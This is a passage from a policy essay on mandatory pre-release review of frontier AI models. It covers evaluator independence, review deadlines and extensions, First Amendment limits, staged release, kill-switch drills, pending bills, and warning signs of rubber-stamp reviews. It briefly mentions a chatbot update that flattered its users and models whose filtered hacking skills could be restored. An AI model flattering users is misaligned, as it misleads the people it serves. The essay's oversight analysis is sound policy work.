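Anthropic's framework contains much of this. Evaluators would have access to unredacted risk reports and the developer's most capable models, and they could publish their concerns. If an evaluator had too little time or access for a sound evaluation, a government agency could treat that as a violation and seek a ban on further deployments until the developer corrected it. Evaluators might then be more willing to complain about short review windows, since a complaint could lead to enforcement.

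There are few qualified evaluators. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the evaluations at first because no independent private market for them exists yet. Khan also doubts that about five frontier developers justify building a private testing industry, since government testers could start sooner and wouldn't depend on those developers for fees.

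As a third option, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The National Security Agency currently sets the secret threshold and decides which models meet it, so an outside assessor could catch mistakes the agency might miss. But the proposal concerns the executive order's hacking tests, and the centres would need other specialists to judge biological risks.

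Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would each hire a licensed private evaluator, called an "independent verification organization" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Developers would have a reason to choose lenient evaluators. To counter this, the bill provides that an evaluator could lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, so that developers would not choose their own.

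Sorting models well would save more testing time than hiring a few extra people. At the earlier example's rate of about 24 frontier models a year, giving every model a 28-day test would take 672 team-days. If eight had the full test and the other 16 had a five-day light test, the total would be

8 × 28 + 16 × 5 = 304 team-days

One team in each speciality could barely manage that if the models arrived at even intervals. They don't, so two teams would be safer. Khan estimates that a House discussion draft from June implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing centre. That is roughly $4 million for each of the 24 models if CAISI spent nothing on its other work.

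### What a developer may do while it waits

As in procurement, the law could allow preparations and forbid only the final step. A developer could finish its safeguards, prepare its servers and announce a launch date "subject to review". It could also sign contracts that take effect only if the reviewer approves the model. A contract that promised a named model by a fixed date would have to specify what happens after a refusal, so that the developer couldn't cite its own penalty clause as a reason for approval.

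Previews need firmer limits because the FRONTIER Act has the same exception for development and evaluation as California's law, so a developer could pass off a preview as a test. A law could cap the number of testers at, say, 20, require their names in advance and forbid them to use the model in their ordinary business. Organisations that defend hospitals or power grids might need a model earlier to fix their software, and the reviewer could approve them individually.

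Nobody outside the review should get the weights before the decision. If the developer replaces the model with a more capable one during the review, the review period should start again. Improved safeguards would need only a retest, since a full restart would punish developers for fixing problems.

### When the deadline passes in silence

Under the plan OpenAI published in June, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, even because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could submit its model when CAISI was busiest.

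If silence counted as refusal, on the other hand, officials could keep a model off the market indefinitely without giving reasons for a court to examine. Allowing one extension with written reasons would be better than either rule. The reviewer could decide by day 42 to extend the review by up to 28 days, to day 70 at the latest. It would first have to state what evaluators still had to find out and why they couldn't do it sooner. The extension would also ease the kind of pressure that seems to lead to worse drug approvals just before a deadline.

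If the reviewer hasn't decided by the deadline, the next step should depend on whether the release is reversible. The developer of a hosted model could begin a small first stage of release, which the reviewer could still stop. Open weights would ideally stay unpublished until the reviewer decided, and the developer could ask a court to order a decision within 14 days.

### Free speech and prior approval

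US constitutional law may not allow that rule for open weights. American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, in which the government stops speech before it takes place. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before they were shown. The Court held that a censor must either approve a film within a short, fixed period or go to court, where the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film and the judge must rule promptly. A rule that left the developer to sue would shift this burden from the government to the developer.

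Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code without an export licence, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The argument for protecting weights is probably weaker than the argument for protecting source code, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while nobody reads billions of model parameters.

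Whether a review needs *Freedman*'s safeguards also depends on its purpose. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system doesn't need them if it applies regardless of the content of speech. Testing whether a model can break into a computer looks closer to that kind of system than testing its political answers. But a judge might still see instructions for making a weapon as content.

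A cautious legislature would follow *Freedman* anyway. The reviewer would have to approve the weights or sue by the deadline, and if it sued, it would have to prove to a judge that publication was too dangerous. If the reviewer did nothing, the developer could publish, and nobody could recall the copies. That is a serious weakness, although an agency too busy to finish its tests might still be able to ask a judge for more time. A court might also find six weeks too long to delay speech.

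### Staged release and recall

An approved system can be released in stages. In the earlier example of fast-growing reliance, undoing a release cost 20 plus 8 for each day of use, and stopped being worthwhile on day 10, when the total reached the expected harm of 100. If the developer instead serves only a tenth of its users for the first 14 days, the cost grows by 0.8 a day and reaches 31.2 on day 14. At the full rate it takes another 8.6 days to reach 100, so lock-in comes between day 22 and day 23.

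Two weeks of limited use would therefore give the reviewer more than 12 extra days to respond, if the expected harm stayed the same. Users might also find flaws that evaluators had missed, though a smaller group would probably find fewer.

The reviewer also needs to know that a recall would work. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A law could go further and require a drill before full release, although no drill can help once a model's weights are published. The developer might move 1% of its traffic to an older model without warning, time the switch and count the customers whose software failed. Many applications in Kim's study switched only after their old model had shut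 down, so a developer that tested only its own servers could miss most of the disruption.

### Appeals, emergencies and political abuse

A developer should be able to appeal a refusal quickly, before a judge who can see the secret evidence. If a developer finds a hole in a model's safeguards, it should install the fix at once, without waiting for approval, and notify the reviewer afterwards. Officials also need the power to stop a model that becomes dangerous after approval.

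For the second kind of emergency, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The developer could then take the case to a federal court in Washington.

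A provisional order could have kept Fable 5 offline for longer than the 18 days the export controls lasted, but Anthropic would have received written reasons. The bill would also bar officials from using any other power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as use by foreign spies.

The bill's threshold for acting is high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes it for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. A review before release could use a lower threshold, since delaying a release by a few more weeks is less disruptive than shutting down a model that people already use.

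Any power to refuse a release can serve political ends. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, described the June order as a major escalation in Anthropic's "growing showdown" with the administration. Anthropic's framework would require officials to hold models of equal capability to the same standards. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, not on its own assessment of the danger.

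That restriction would make abuse harder, but it could also protect a dangerous model. If a government laboratory found a serious flaw that the independent evaluator had missed, the agency might have to wait for the evaluator to agree. Anthropic would be subject to the rule, so it has an interest in keeping it narrow. It would be safer to let officials use their own evidence but make them defend it in court within days.

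The Federation of American Scientists also proposes publishing the criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive models early. Officials would find it harder to reward a friendly company or exclude a critic if everyone could see who qualified. Independent assessors would offer less protection against deliberate abuse, since the agencies would keep the final decision and could ignore them.

### A minor update and an open-weight release

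Suppose a developer changes the way an approved chatbot formats its answers. The developer notifies the reviewer and supplies automated test results showing that the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards haven't changed since the last full review. The reviewer then has three working days to ask for more evidence. If nothing looks wrong, the developer releases the update that week. The reviewer's silence can safely count as approval here because the previous version is still available.

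This quick route wouldn't catch every bad update. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users would probably have passed, since it had no new ability to cause a catastrophe. But OpenAI reversed that update within days, and a 42-day wait for every change of tone would also delay useful corrections.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of how the calendar would apply to an open-weight release. If Moonshot had given evaluators access on 23 October, the day of the hosted launch, the decision would have come by 4 December, 30 days after Moonshot actually published the weights. Evaluators would also have needed to check whether someone with the weights could restore the hacking skills that Moonshot had filtered out. If that check had required the full extension, the decision would have come by 1 January 2027.

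Earlier notice would have prevented most of this delay. If the model was ready to test on 11 September, a 42-day review would have ended on 23 October. Moonshot could then have launched both versions on its original dates, unless evaluators had found a problem or needed more time. But Moonshot is a Chinese company, so an American reviewer couldn't have made it wait.

### Rivals and lost benefits

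The best argument against a purely national review is that if American developers have to wait and some foreign ones don't, customers may move to models that nobody has reviewed. The American lead may be small, since Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matches the best closed models. A developer with a six-week lead could lose all of it during a 42-day wait.

A fixed wait doesn't grow with each release, though. A developer that launches a model every two months could still do so, but each launch would come six weeks later. If the review ran during internal use, the delay might be only the week or two needed to check the final version. The rule could also cover foreign companies that sell hosted models in the United States. Foreign open-weight models would then be the main gap, and only similar rules in other countries would fully close it.

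Developers will also argue that blocking a model is pointless when a rival's open-weight model can already do the same thing. The FRONTIER Act partly excludes this defence. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source isn't another AI model of this kind. One open release therefore couldn't by itself lower the standard for the next. However, a reviewer might hold back a model that adds very little to the danger.

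Waiting also delays benefits. Let *v* be the extra benefit of the new model for each day of use, compared with the models people already have, and let *D* be the delay in days. Let *p* be the chance that the review prevents a serious harm of size *H*. The delay is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *v* × *D*

If *v* is 1, *D* is 42 and *p* is 1%, the harm has to exceed 4,200, or about eleven and a half years of the model's extra benefit. If the review overlaps with internal use and delays launch by only 10 days, the harm has to exceed 1,000, or less than three years' benefit. These figures are invented, but they show why a full six-week delay makes sense only for models that might do very serious harm. A model that might find treatments for deadly diseases has a high *v*, though researchers could get early access without a public launch.

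### Where the current proposals stop

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its energy and science committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Targeted News Service reported on 19 November that Rep. Lori Trahan had released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow. The July version requires developers to publish a report before or at deployment, but doesn't require them to wait for approval. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, also on 23 July. It would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a slowdown or shutdown. Officials could use this power only after someone had noticed the danger.

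An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to authorization before deployment. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed it in 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, nobody could deploy a model above 10²⁶ operations without complying with an evaluation programme at the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part in tests, however, which is a weaker requirement than having to pass them. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the tests would give developers feedback and help the department design permanent rules. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

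Senate leaders have also been negotiating a stronger measure. It would let the government block certain unsafe releases and let developers challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In September, the negotiators hadn't published a text and disagreed about who should run the tests. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell released her own framework, which includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In November, three House members released another outline, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

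| Proposal | Would developers have to wait before release? | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | No, it adds assessors to a voluntary review | Nobody, under the order it would amend |
| Unsigned hazard-level framework | Not stated | Not stated; federal examiners would work inside companies |
| OpenAI's June plan | Yes, until the evaluation or its deadline | Nobody |
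| Anthropic's framework | No fixed wait | An agency, possibly only through a court |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No | The Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | The Homeland Security Secretary |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes, until they comply with the programme | The law itself bars release without compliance |
| Senate leaders' draft, as reported | Not settled | The government, subject to a court challenge |

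The unsigned framework's embedded examiners could shorten a review considerably. They would have full access to companies' models and facilities and would check safeguards during development, so they would already know something about a model when its review began. But examiners who work beside the same staff for years may become reluctant to embarrass them. Regular rotation would help, and so would leaving the final decision to somebody outside the company.

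Voluntary early access is easier to start, but either side can end it. Anthropic said when it announced its framework in June that it already submitted its systems to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment. By September it had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK institute access. A compulsory wait would at least require the developer to explain a missing test before launch.

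### How to recognise an empty review

Even a legal power to refuse models can become a formality. Outsiders won't see the secret tests, but they can check the dates and published decisions.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Developers announce firm launch dates before testing ends, and never move them | They submitted early and had already fixed the problems |
| Most approvals come in the last few days before the deadline | Developers used all the time allowed for their response |
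| Many models reach the public because a deadline passed in silence | They were minor updates |
| Evaluators say their tests were unfinished, but the reviewer never extends a review | The missing tests couldn't have changed the decision |
| Decisions repeat the developer's own account or give no reasons | Publishing the details would help attackers |
| Nobody reports how long a recall drill took | The reviewer checked the results in private |

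Secrecy makes most of these signs harder to read, but a reviewer could keep the dangerous details secret and still publish how many days evaluators had, which version they tested and whether they finished.

A perfect approval record can be weak evidence that reviewers are too lenient. Suppose one model in ten needs new safeguards or a delay. If reviewers do their job, the chance that they approve 24 models in a row without conditions is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, so a year of such approvals would be suspicious. If only one model in twenty needs a change, the chance rises to about 29%, and the same record would be much less suspicious. Developers may also fix problems before the decision because they expect a strict review, so outsiders should look for safeguards that changed during testing as well as for refusals.

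An independent auditor could test the reviewers by submitting a model with a planted weakness, without telling them. The auditor would later publish whether they had found it.
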